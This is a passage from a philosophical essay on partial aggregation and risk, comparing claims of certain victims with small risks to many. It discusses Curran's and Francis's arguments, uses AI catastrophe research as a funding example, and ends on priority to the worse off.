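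The verdict depends on both the total harm and how it is divided. If the same total fell on 400 people, each losing the equivalent of ten years, their claims would probably be relevant and could outweigh the 50 deaths.

But the test may not settle cases in the middle, because people disagree about how much we must sacrifice for a stranger. Taurek noticed deep disagreement even about whether someone should give up an arm to save a stranger's life. A person who accepts Singer's strong principle will think we must give up a great deal, and therefore that few lesser harms are relevant to a death.

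### From headaches to a death

Norcross's main argument resembles the devil's series of offers, with severity in place of probability. Hardly anyone thinks that one mild ankle sprain is worse than billions of mild headaches, so enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, and enough mutilations can outweigh a death. If there were four steps and each took a thousand cases, a trillion headaches would be worse than one death.

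To avoid this conclusion, we must either find a step where no number of slightly smaller harms outweighs the larger one, or deny that the steps combine. Partial aggregation does the second, because it treats neighbouring harms as relevant to each other but headaches as irrelevant to death. This makes its ranking circular, since enough harms at each step outweigh those at the step before, but no number of headaches outweighs a death.

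Norcross illustrates the problem with a runaway trolley with three cars. The driver can send them all down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car will go down each track and cause all three. Suppose one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whichever track he chooses, another would have been better. Norcross would rather accept that enough headaches are worse than a death than accept this ranking.

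Norcross adds that most of us already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government must impose one. One reply is that drivers accept a small risk for their own benefit, but Norcross points out that higher limits also kill children who had no choice about travelling and people who never go near a car but die from the extra pollution.

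Someone can accept his chain of comparisons without thinking that we may kill an innocent person to cure headaches. As Tomlin notes, a person can favour full aggregation when deciding whom to save and still believe that killing is worse than letting die.

### Replies to the cycles

A circle is more troubling in a ranking of outcomes than in a rule about whom to help. "Better than" seems transitive almost by definition, but Tomlin argues that we should not expect the same of "ought to be chosen over". Suppose we are awarding a prize. Other people would be happiest if A won, less happy if B won and least happy if C won, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian should then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

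Voorhoeve's rules can also give an answer when three groups compete. In one of his cases, we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Suppose losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. With all three options available, the claims of the billion do not count, and we should prevent the paraplegia. If we could not save the dying person, the claims of the billion would count, and we should save their fingers.

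Critics find this perplexing, because it makes our choice depend on whether we could save someone we won't save either way. Voorhoeve replies that promises can work the same way. Suppose you would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker, which is your right. An old friend then asks to use your spare room, as you once promised he could. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The friend's request therefore changes what you may do, even if he never stays with you.

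The comparison makes the view less strange, but a health ministry that used it would still have to consider all its options together. If it compared them two at a time, it would switch from the fingers to the dying patient, from the dying patient to the paraplegia, and from the paraplegia back to the fingers.

### Groups with mixed harms

Tomlin finds these replies convincing, but he thinks partial aggregation fails when the same group contains both grave and slight harms. Most real programmes are like this, including Programme A. He objects that the fourth rule does not make clear which claim we should use as the standard of relevance.

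We could judge which claims are relevant by comparing them with the strongest claim in either group. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten people from severe impairment. The crew then learns that someone among the 100 is dying. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, so the mild impairments no longer count. If ten severe impairments outweigh one death, the crew must turn the boat around, which means that discovering a dying person in the larger group has made that group less worth saving.

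Alternatively, we could compare each claim only with those in the other group. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one person facing death. We then add one person with mild impairment to the dying person's group and a billion people with mild impairment to the other. The one person's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairment, while the billion claims don't count because they are compared with death. The single extra claim may be enough to reverse the decision.

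Tomlin finds similar faults in two further rules and fears that no rule will avoid them all. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* offers a more optimistic answer to a related problem that the philosopher Joe Horton raised. It argues that partial aggregation can avoid letting a few weak claims outweigh many stronger ones, but only if it allows that two groups which each lose separately may win when combined. The paper treats this result as tolerable. A funder would then get different answers depending on whether it judged programmes separately or as a package.

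### The three islands

In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) uses the circle to construct a case where partial aggregation seems worse for everyone. A ship is carrying medicine to three islands. Without it, the only inhabitant of island A will die, a thousand people on B will each lose an arm, and a million on C will each lose a finger. If the captain can reach only two islands, partial aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

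In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is near one island and can reach one other. The three possibilities are equally likely:

- A is near and B is farther away.
- B is near and C is farther away.
- C is near and A is farther away.

In each case, partial aggregation favours the farther island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain always goes to the nearer island or always goes to the farther one, and those on the farther island suffer a stressful delay, so the islanders would all prefer a captain who went to the nearer island.

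A defender can apply the view to each person's prospects beforehand, and so recommend the nearer island, or to what happens in each possible outcome, and so recommend the farther one. This choice matters whenever harms are uncertain.

Full aggregation avoids these puzzles, and its conclusions about trivial harms can be less shocking in practice than they sound. If a headache is a ten-billionth as bad as a death, giving one to each of the eight billion people alive would still be less bad than killing one of them. The two views differ more over middling harms, such as the 100,000 in our example. But even then, someone who favours full aggregation would prevent the 50 deaths if each lesser harm were less than 1/2,000 as bad as a death, which is about as bad as losing a week of life.

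### How grave the worst cases are

Under full aggregation, each additional victim of an everyday harm adds to its importance, and the total has no limit. Under Voorhoeve's view, a harm could affect another million people and still weigh no more when compared with a single death, though the numbers would matter when comparing it with harms of a similar size. Anyone who ranks an everyday harm above a fatal one therefore needs to show more than that it is widespread.

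The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that, on this view, every public health system is wrong to spend money on minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that a minor ailment can have grave consequences for a few people. An untreated cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will happen to somebody. If 60 of the 100,000 people in our example would die of complications, preventing the lesser harms would save 60 lives and rank above preventing the 50 deaths, even though the other 99,940 claims would still count for nothing.

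Voorhoeve adds that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a health system that also treats minor ailments. If so, treating them takes nothing away from dying patients. Minor and grave claims did compete in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranking treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective. Voorhoeve takes the public outrage that followed as support for his view, though people may have thought only that the officials overvalued dental work.

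It also matters whether the same people are harmed repeatedly, because the strength of a person's claim depends on their total loss. If the 100,000 lesser harms fell on 1,000 people, each would suffer a hundred of them, the equivalent of losing about four years of life. A person might be allowed to avoid that loss instead of saving a stranger's life, and if so, the claims would be relevant to a death. Together they would still amount to 100 deaths, enough to rank above the 50. To compare an everyday harm with a fatal one, a partial aggregator therefore needs to know how often it happens, how many people it affects, and how badly.

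## Certain harm to a few against a small risk to many

Comparing people's claims is simple when we know what each person will lose, but Programme B lowers the risk of death for 800 million people by one in ten million each. We could give each of them a claim against death, or a claim discounted by its probability to a ten-millionth of a death. If a death takes away forty years of life, a ten-millionth of that loss is about two minutes.

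### Claims before and after a lottery

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a case in which these approaches conflict. A disease will kill exactly one of a million people, but nobody can find out which one. A pill would protect everyone but cause nausea, which is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million risk of death.

An ex ante claim depends on how an action changes a person's prospects. The pill makes everybody's prospects slightly worse, so all million people have a weak ex ante claim against it and nobody has one in its favour. If we go by these claims, we should withhold the pill. An ex post claim depends on what happens to people in the possible outcomes. Somebody will die without the pill, and that person has a far stronger claim than anyone who would merely feel sick. If we go by ex post claims, and no amount of nausea can outweigh a death,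 we should give the pill.

The person who will die is a statistical victim, because we know only that the disease will kill someone. If a test showed that it would kill Maria, she would be an identified victim, and she would have a strong claim under both approaches.

Each approach has awkward results in public health. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but it will almost certainly kill some of them, so ex post claims seem to forbid it. Ex ante claims allow it, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that they cannot explain why we owe compensation to the people such practices harm.

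Most people seem to care more about identified victims than about unidentified ones. According to *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein think the main cause is that identified victims form a group whose members will all die without help. People also worry more about a vaccine's side effects when only a tenth of the population is susceptible than when everyone is, even if about a thousand people will die either way. If Jenni and Loewenstein are right, people are responding to how much risk each person bears, which is also what ex ante claims measure.

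### Ten patients or 100 million people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies both kinds of claim to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can either treat ten patients who will certainly die without his help and almost certainly live with it, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his money would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment. Curran argues that anyone who rejects full aggregation, including a partial aggregator, must conclude that Arthur ought to treat the patients.

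She uses the case as a model for efforts to help people in the far future. She assumes that future people have claims just as we do, so her argument does not depend on giving them less weight because they don't exist yet.

Ex ante, each patient's chance of survival rises from zero to nearly one, while each member of the public gains one chance in two million. If we compare people one at a time, the patients clearly come first. A partial aggregator must also decide whether the public's claims are relevant. Under Curran's sacrifice test, adapted from Voorhoeve, this depends on whether the person with the weaker claim may put their own claim first.

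In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Nobody else can help, and the child will probably die if Harry does nothing. Drivers cannot see far along the road, so there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill Harry as he crosses. Curran thinks most people would agree that he must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one, just as a headache is not relevant to a death. She adds that nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects.

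A utilitarian would also tell Harry to cross, so his case doesn't settle the matter. He is the only person at risk, and his small chance of dying is a much smaller expected harm than the child's death. If 100 million people each had to run a one-in-two-million risk to save ten patients, about 50 of them would die, and it is less obvious that they should all agree. To reach Curran's conclusion, we have to accept that a claim too weak to count on its own still doesn't count when many people have similar claims. Partial aggregators already say this about headaches, but small risks lead to deaths when enough people run them, and headaches don't.

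### When everyone's risk comes true together

Ex post claims might seem to favor the public, since they can be strong even when no particular person is in much danger. Suppose the 100 million risks were independent, like the risks of a rare side effect. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. The research would save about 50 people from death and the treatment would save ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

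However, an AI catastrophe of this kind would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Curran therefore counts 100 million ex post claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995%, because the research has only a one-in-two-million chance of making a difference. Each claim is then as weak as it was ex ante, and she again concludes that it isn't relevant to the patients' claims.

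Curran treats the two versions differently because she thinks Arthur must be able to justify his choice to the patients. If the risks are independent, he can tell them that about 50 other people would have died if he had treated them. If the risks are linked, he cannot say this, because treating them would almost certainly have harmed nobody. She thinks an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen.

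Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. The public's claims against death would then count, and even after discounting they would add up to 50 deaths. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but pass over an island whose only inhabitant would face a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. If we compared the harms before discounting, his possible death would exclude the passengers' convenience, however small the risk, and we could never open the route. Her reply works against anyone who uses undiscounted claims to decide both what a claim excludes and whether it is excluded. But we could discount a claim only when deciding whether it excludes others.

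### A small reduction or a small risk

Arthur's catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with, and some real risks may be much larger. Curran replies that the small size of the reduction weakens the claims, whatever the initial risk. In Programme B, for example, the initial risk is 10,000 times as high as in Arthur's case, but each person gains only a fifth as much, so their claims are weaker still.

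She allows two exceptions. A few actions, such as leaving money in trust, may have a high probability of helping future people. And if future people are likely to be very badly off, we might give extra weight to even a slight improvement in their prospects.

The initial risk still matters, because we cannot reduce a risk by more than its full size. In another of Curran's cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million people. A government can make the city safe or pay for one man's life-saving treatment. Protecting the city would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, but it would improve each resident's chance of survival by only one in 2,000. Her argument supports treating the man, which she admits is hard to accept.

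One response is to judge many such projects together. If a government protects 1,000 towns from separate floods, each with a 1% chance of happening, it can expect about ten floods and can expect the defences to save lives. The residents' ex post claims then need hardly any discount. Even if a programme had only a 70% chance of saving anyone, a partial aggregator could still add up the claims, though someone who compares people one at a time could not. Curran objects that judging projects together could justify a useless project because of the useful ones funded alongside it.

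This response does not work for Programme B. Even if all 100,000 towns in our earlier example funded programmes like it and removed the whole risk, there would still be a 99% chance that they had saved nobody, because the towns all faced the same possible catastrophe, and it had only a 1% chance of happening.

Curran also distinguishes between dangers that are unlikely and remedies that may not work. Engineers know how to make buildings that survive earthquakes, so those buildings will probably save lives eventually. We know much less about how to influence the very far future, and waiting doesn't make our efforts more reliable. A well-tested way of shutting down a dangerous AI would resemble earthquake-proofing, but research that might someday lead to such a method would not. And if the catastrophe could happen within our lifetimes, as in Arthur's case, doubts about controlling the distant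 future don't show that we can do little about it.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from Taurek's more extreme view and also concludes that it favours the near to medium term. This is partly because our efforts are less likely to make a difference to any later person. Curran is less certain. She thinks a plausible theory should at least permit work on catastrophic risks and should also forbid letting a man die to spare a crowd some inconvenience, but she suggests that there may be no consistent theory that does both.

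### Statistical victims

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024), the philosopher Tomi Francis accepts partial aggregation but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his main case, eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance that they will all die, and 100 Texans will certainly die. We know everybody's name and can help only one group. Saving the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths in expectation, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, for the reasons Curran gives.

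Francis begins with a lottery that will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random, unless we intervene. We can save either them or Ted, a Californian who is certain to die without our help. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so on the usual ex ante view their claims are irrelevant and we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is surely false. He then imagines a more extreme case, in which the lottery will kill a trillion people out of a quintillion and Ted stands to lose only his left hand. Each person's risk is now one in a million, so we would apparently have to save Ted's hand.

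His next step is the Individualist Restriction on Claims, under which the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many equally strong claims oppose it, or on whether we could satisfy other people's claims at the same time. Partial aggregators object that full aggregation lets many weak claims win just because there are so many of them, and the restriction is meant to capture that objection.

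The argument then runs as follows:

1. We should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, because their claims are relevant to his.
2. A New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if nobody else were in the lottery.
3. If we link the New Yorkers' fates, so that they all die or all live, each still has a one-in-10,000 risk and therefore the same claim.
4. Their claims are therefore relevant to the Texans' claims, and 800 expected deaths outweigh 100.

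Someone who sides with Curran could object that we want to save the 800 because 800 people will otherwise die, but once the fates are linked, almost certainly nobody will die. On this objection, though, whether a claim is relevant depends on what happens to other people, which the restriction rules out. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to accept the restriction.

### The fair and unfair lotteries

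Francis supports the restriction by showing what happens to ex post views without it. In the Fair Lottery, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the draw or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. In the Unfair Lottery, Ted holds all 99 million tickets. In both lotteries, there is a 99% chance that somebody will die if the draw goes ahead.

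On ex post views, the lotteries are equivalent because it matters whether someone dies, but not who. We should clearly save Ted from a 99% risk of death, regardless of any broken fingers. So on these views we should also stop the Fair Lottery, and the broken fingers must be irrelevant.

Now suppose Bill is the only person in the draw and holds one ticket, so his risk of death is one in 100 million. We may surely ignore that risk to prevent 99 million broken fingers, since we already impose small risks on pedestrians when we drive someone with a single broken finger to hospital. So the fingers are relevant when Bill is alone but stop being relevant when 99 million people like him join the draw, even though his risk is the same.

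A defender could say that "someone" in the Fair Lottery has a strong claim, even if we don't know who. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has argued that this someone is not a fiction, because the victim will be a real person. Francis replies that if we lined up everyone in the lottery, we would find 99 million people with a tiny risk and nobody with a 99% risk. A claim has to belong to a person, and none of them could hold the strong one. Otsuka's description seems natural after the draw, once there is a victim, but before the draw it is hard to say whose claim it is.

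### Three kinds of strength

If small risks of death are strong enough to compete with certain death, we might expect them to exclude broken fingers too. Francis avoids this result by separating three things philosophers usually mean by the strength of a claim.

| Kind of strength | What it decides | How Francis measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | How much a relevant claim adds to the total | Expected loss |
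| Relevance-retaining | Whether a claim still counts beside a stronger one | The worst harm the person might suffer |
| Irrelevance-making | Whether a claim excludes weaker ones | Expected loss |

Each New Yorker might die, so the New Yorkers' claims still count beside the Texans'. We discount the New Yorkers' claims only when calculating their total, so they add up to 800 deaths. Everyone's claim in the Fair Lottery, including Bill's, is discounted too heavily to exclude anybody's broken finger, but Ted's 99% risk in the Unfair Lottery does exclude the fingers.

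This also answers Curran's flight-path objection. The islander's tiny risk cannot exclude the passengers' convenience from consideration, so enough passengers can justify the route. But Francis's view does not prevent fanaticism, since a claim to avoid a possible death never becomes irrelevant merely because the death is unlikely. Anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities needs a separate reason.

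The view also depends on how we describe the people at risk. Suppose a virus will kill Superman, and we know only that he is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could say that each man has a claim against a 50% risk of death, or that Superman has a claim against certain death. Francis suggests that each person's claim should match their own assessment of their risk, provided that they have the same information as we do. Superman presumably knows who he is, which is more than we know, so Francis leaves this case open.

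### Horton's objection

The philosopher Joe Horton objects to any theory of this kind. Suppose we can either save one randomly chosen Californian from death or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. If there are enough Texans, both Francis's view and the usual ex ante view imply that we should prevent the migraines, because each Californian's risk of death is too small to rule out counting them. But if we knew who the Californian was, both views imply that no number of migraines could outweigh the death. Horton finds this combination bizarre, since partial aggregation was supposed to put saving a life ahead of preventing any number of trivial harms.

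Francis replies that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint that nobody has when the victim is unknown. He also thinks we already accept such trade-offs. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. In-flight entertainment systems account for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people think we obviously must stop making them. But if making them leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, stopping would seem much more reasonable.

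The example shows that people react differently to identified deaths, but this may be only because they overlook deaths they cannot trace to a cause. Somebody who learned that screens on planes killed 200 strangers a year might decide that airlines should stop buying them. Francis concedes that anyone who still insists on preventing the statistical death should probably give up the Individualist Restriction.

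### Steuwer and Frick on individual prospects

The philosopher Bastian Steuwer accepts that we might save Ted instead of the 800 New Yorkers. According to Francis, Steuwer argues that describing the choice as one in which 800 people die begs the question, because we could equally say that eight million people each face a small risk. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that the second doesn't make the deaths unimportant. Steuwer also points out that preferring to save the 800 leads to circular preferences when combined with other plausible claims, but partial aggregation leads to them even without risk.

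His main defence is that the alternatives are worse. *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (Steuwer 2021) tests several ways of combining ex post claims with partial aggregation. One would count only the worst-off person's claim in each outcome. A linked risk to millions of people would then produce a single, heavily discounted claim, which might be too weak to exclude even sore throats, however many people could die.

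Another approach considers everyone's claims in each possible outcome. Suppose Anne is trapped in a mine, and the money for her rescue could instead cure any number of sore throats. There is a very small chance that she is already dead. If we decide separately for each outcome which claims are relevant, the sore throats count in the outcome where she is dead, because nobody has a stronger claim in that case. Enough sore throats will outweigh her claim, even though she is almost certainly alive. If we instead let her possible claim exclude weaker claims in every outcome, even the smallest chance of saving her would outweigh relieving any number of people's chronic pain.

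We could discount each person's claim by its probability before comparing claims, but this fails when we don't know who is in danger. Suppose 10,000 people were on a sinking ship, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one is still alive. Each person's claim is then discounted to one in 20,000, which may be too weak to rule out giving small benefits to a crowd instead. If we knew who the possible survivor was, a 50% chance of saving that person would rule this out. Steuwer concludes that nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory ex post view. The usual ex ante view also gives the unknown survivor little protection, so the ship is a special problem for ex post theorists only because they set out to avoid this result.

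Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting claims by objective risk, meaning the chance that exists in the world, rather than by our uncertainty. If 800 people already carry an undetected fatal disease, each has a strong claim even though we cannot name them. This removes many of the troubling cases, and Francis's lotteries remain troubling only because he stipulates that nothing yet determines who will die. The approach would be hard to apply to Programme B, because the 1% probability of catastrophe may mostly reflect our ignorance. The 800 million people have a full claim to be saved if the catastrophe is already bound to happen and the programme would stop it, but no claim if it is bound not to happen.

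Johann Frick, who also defends ex ante claims, admits that they are only part of morality. He thinks we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can outweigh the claims and favour saving the 800. But if we simply add up those reasons, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. Frick recognises that his account of these reasons must avoid this, and Francis replies that a rule which did so would already be the theory of partial aggregation under risk that we are looking for. This is a fair criticism of Frick's view as a complete theory. A funder could still accept that individual complaints are not the only thing that matters, especially when they favour preventing one death over preventing 800.

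### Predictable and unpredictable deaths

The 800 New Yorkers and the 80 people whom Programme B saves in expectation are all statistical victims, but we can predict the number of deaths only in the New York lottery. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that society often protects people less from an unlikely event than from a risk whose death toll it can predict, and they see no ethical reason for this.

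Lipsitch and colleagues give two reasons in particular why people protect too little against unlikely disasters. Common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities, and people often have rational incentives to act as if a risk were lower than it is. A company with £10 million, for example, cannot pay for a £1 billion disaster, so it has too little reason to prevent one. They treat this as a market failure and suggest that governments might correct it through regulation or compulsory liability insurance.

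They add that a whole society may be able to predict deaths that one agent cannot. If 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident this year, each laboratory can expect none, but their regulator should expect about one. Curran could accept this, because the regulator has good reason to expect that stricter rules will save somebody. The disagreement remains for a single catastrophe that threatens everyone at once, which even a world government could not predict.

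Official cost-benefit analysis makes no such distinction. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) estimates the value per statistical life for 182 member states of the World Health Organization, with a global average of 3.76 million international dollars in 2024. At that figure, cutting 100,000 people's risk of death by one in 100,000 is worth $3.76 million whether the risks are independent or linked, because either way it prevents one death in expectation. This doesn't prove Curran wrong, but governments that followed her argument would have to change how they value safety.

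### The two programmes

If we know which 20 people Programme A would save, and they are certain to die without it, Curran's argument favours A. Each of them would gain forty years, while each beneficiary of Programme B would gain about two minutes in expectation, so B's claims are irrelevant. It would still favour A if A prevented only one death, or if B protected eight billion people.

The ex ante part of Curran's argument is weaker if nobody knows who the 20 are. Suppose Programme A prevented only those deaths and spread its protection evenly over 800 million people. Each would gain about half a minute from A and two minutes from B, so B would rank first. She could still favour A on ex post grounds, because it is certain to save somebody.

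Francis's view also ranks A above B, but for a different reason. The possible deaths in the catastrophe remain relevant to the 20 certain deaths, so Programme B counts for its full 80. But each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe is too small to exclude the 100,000 lesser harms, which add 100 to A's total. A therefore ranks higher, by 120 to 80. Without the lesser harms, B would rank higher, by 80 to 20.

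Horton's objection applies to this result. If Programme B instead saved 80 known people from certain death, and each lesser harm were too slight to be relevant to a death, the 100,000 lesser harms would no longer count. B would then rank higher because it would prevent 80 deaths to A's 20. On Francis's view, therefore, the everyday harms decide the ranking only because the 80 deaths are statistical. A full aggregator would choose A in both cases.

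### How large a reduction would be enough

For Francis, even a very small reduction in risk counts if enough people share it, so no minimum is needed. Curran's argument applies only when the reduction for each person is large enough. Her sacrifice test doesn't say how large, but we can compare reductions in risk with the losses they equal in expectation.

| Reduction in each person's risk of death | Expected gain in life | How to achieve it in our example |
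|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 minutes | Fund Programme B |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3½ hours | Fund 100 such programmes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 weeks | Fund 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 months | Fund all 100,000 and remove the risk |
| 1 in 6 | Nearly 7 years | Impossible, since the risk is only 1% |

To illustrate how relevance works, Steuwer supposes that a claim drops out if a competing claim is at least six times as strong. On that rule, a reduction in someone's risk of death would have to exceed one in six to compete with certain death. Even a government that could remove the whole 1% risk would have to save one known person instead and accept eight million expected deaths. This is the volcano case on a much larger scale, and it gives strong reason to doubt any theory that discounts claims before applying such a rule.

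The sacrifice test might set a lower threshold. Many people would say Harry need not cross the road if doing so carried a one-in-100 risk of death. If they are right, the claims of 800 million people facing that risk become relevant, and together they far outweigh Programme A. The threshold would then lie between Harry's original risk and one in 100. A government removing the whole catastrophic risk could count those claims, but a single town funding Programme B could not.

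Few donors could lower the risk of catastrophe by even one in 1,000. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers it by one in 100,000, which is worth about three and a half hours to each person. If the initial risk is 5%, the same spending lowers it by one in 2,000, which is worth about a week each. To give everyone the equivalent of five months, someone would have to cut the risk from 5% to 4%.

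A government might manage this if it could stop the most dangerous uses of AI altogether. An AI developer could manage it only if its own systems created a risk that large, and it could then remove the risk by not building them. The people with competing claims would then usually be customers who lose a useful product, not patients who will otherwise die. Even if we discount the risk as Curran does, a one-in-1,000 risk of death is as serious as losing two weeks of life, which could easily outweigh the loss of a better chatbot. The developer would face a choice closer to Arthur's if delaying the system also delayed a medical treatment that would save lives.

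## When a smaller harm can rightly come first

We have mostly ranked harms by how bad they are, how likely they are and how they are spread among their victims. A harm that ranks lower on all these counts can still come first if the agent caused it or its victims are already badly off. It can also come first if the larger harm can wait or someone else is better placed to prevent the larger harm.

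### Harms the agent has caused

The public body is not to blame for the harm that either of its programmes would prevent, but many real agents have to choose between addressing a harm they caused and a larger one they did not. Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes our duties not to harm others, but whether we have any duty to help them is controversial. In *Interview with Professor Thomas Pogge* (Berges, 2007), Pogge says he believes in both kinds of duty, but that duties not to harm are "more stringent" when the stakes are equal for everyone involved.

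In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge (2007) compares two people who each end up $80 better off. One ignores an appeal to sponsor a child in Mali, and the child predictably dies. The other kills a child for $80. Pogge thinks the second person is clearly worse, even though nobody can draw an exact line between acting and failing to act.

This difference can put a smaller harm ahead of a larger one. Suppose a company sells a calculator for drug doses, and a fault in it will injure ten patients unless the company spends £1 million on a recall. A charity could use the same money to prevent twenty equally bad injuries elsewhere. A bystander with £1 million should probably give it to the charity, but the company should recall the calculator, because it would otherwise be responsible for injuring the ten patients.

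The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a similar case from Hanna (2014). A woman has poisoned a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon, and she can either warn him or save five other people from drowning. If she had nothing to do with the poison, she should save the five, but because she put it there, it seems she must warn the man. However, she may not drive over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain road to deliver a warning, even if that is the only way to save five people who are about to drink from the pot. A duty to stop a harm one has set in motion therefore seems stricter than a duty to help strangers, but weaker than a duty not to cause a new harm.

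If Programme A prevented only its 20 deaths, it would rank below Programme B by 80 to 20. But suppose a leak from the public body's own waterworks was about to cause those 20 deaths. The poisoner must save her victim even when she could save five times as many people instead. Programme B saves only four times as many people as Programme A, so the same reasoning would favour Programme A.

James Rachels questioned whether the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Warren Quinn replied that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that this doesn't make an unjustified killing worse than an unjustified failure to save. Similarly, the police need less justification than other people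 to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a burglar.

Persson (2013) raises an objection more relevant to priorities. He asks why people should care more about the wrongs they commit themselves than about equally serious wrongs in general, and finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in the idea. The five drowning people might complain that the poisoner is letting them die to keep her own record clean. The best reply is that she owes the warning to the man because he is in danger only because of her. This explains why his claim on her is special, but not how many drowning people would outweigh it.

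Almost everything we do will harm somebody in the distant future. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should therefore do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that the stricter standard for causing harm depends on how an action changes people's risks, judged beforehand. Buying a loaf of bread may eventually contribute to somebody's death, but unlike releasing a dangerous product, it doesn't raise anyone's risk in a way the shopper could know about.

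Responsibility is also hard to assign when many agents contribute to a harm. Pogge admits that shoppers cannot trace how their purchases affect poor people abroad. He expects more of large companies, because their executives could find out whether a factory is making people ill, and the effects are no less foreseeable if they don't ask. An AI developer that keeps records of how people use its system is in a similar position. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) hold developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with nearly all of its risks.

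However, a developer may be responsible for both kinds of harm. If its current product injures some users and its next one might cause a catastrophe, it has a strict duty to prevent each, so responsibility alone doesn't put the users first. Funding research on catastrophes also doesn't excuse the developer from compensating the users it injured. Outsiders who caused neither harm must choose between them on other grounds. They may still have strict duties, since Gilabert (2005) argues in *The duty to eradicate global poverty* that having caused harm is sufficient but not necessary for a duty of justice to assist people.

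### Priority to the worse off

A smaller harm may matter more if it happens to someone who is already badly off. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with two children, one healthy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish or to a city where the second child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the second child, though other considerations might outweigh this.

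The general idea, which Parfit calls the Priority View, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Someone could hold this view without thinking that equality is good in itself. If a disaster blinded everyone who could see, people would be more equal, and anyone who values equality for its own sake would have to call this an improvement in one way. On the Priority View, the disaster would be no improvement at all, because it would benefit nobody.

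The view leaves open how much priority to give the worse off. In one of Parfit's examples, A is at a well-being level of 20 and B is at 10, and we could change these levels to 25 and 9. Suppose each extra unit matters half as much when it goes to someone at twice the level. A's gain of five then counts about twice as much as B's loss of one, so we should make the change. If each extra unit matters only a quarter as much at twice the level, B's loss counts slightly more and we should not. Parfit thinks we have to use our judgement. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends giving priority to the worse off but argues that the full view fails.

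Suppose Programme A prevented 50,000 lesser harms instead of 100,000. It would then prevent the equivalent of 70 deaths and rank below Programme B's 80. If the lesser harms fell on destitute people and we gave those harms 1.5 times the weight, Programme A's total would rise to 95 and it would rank first.

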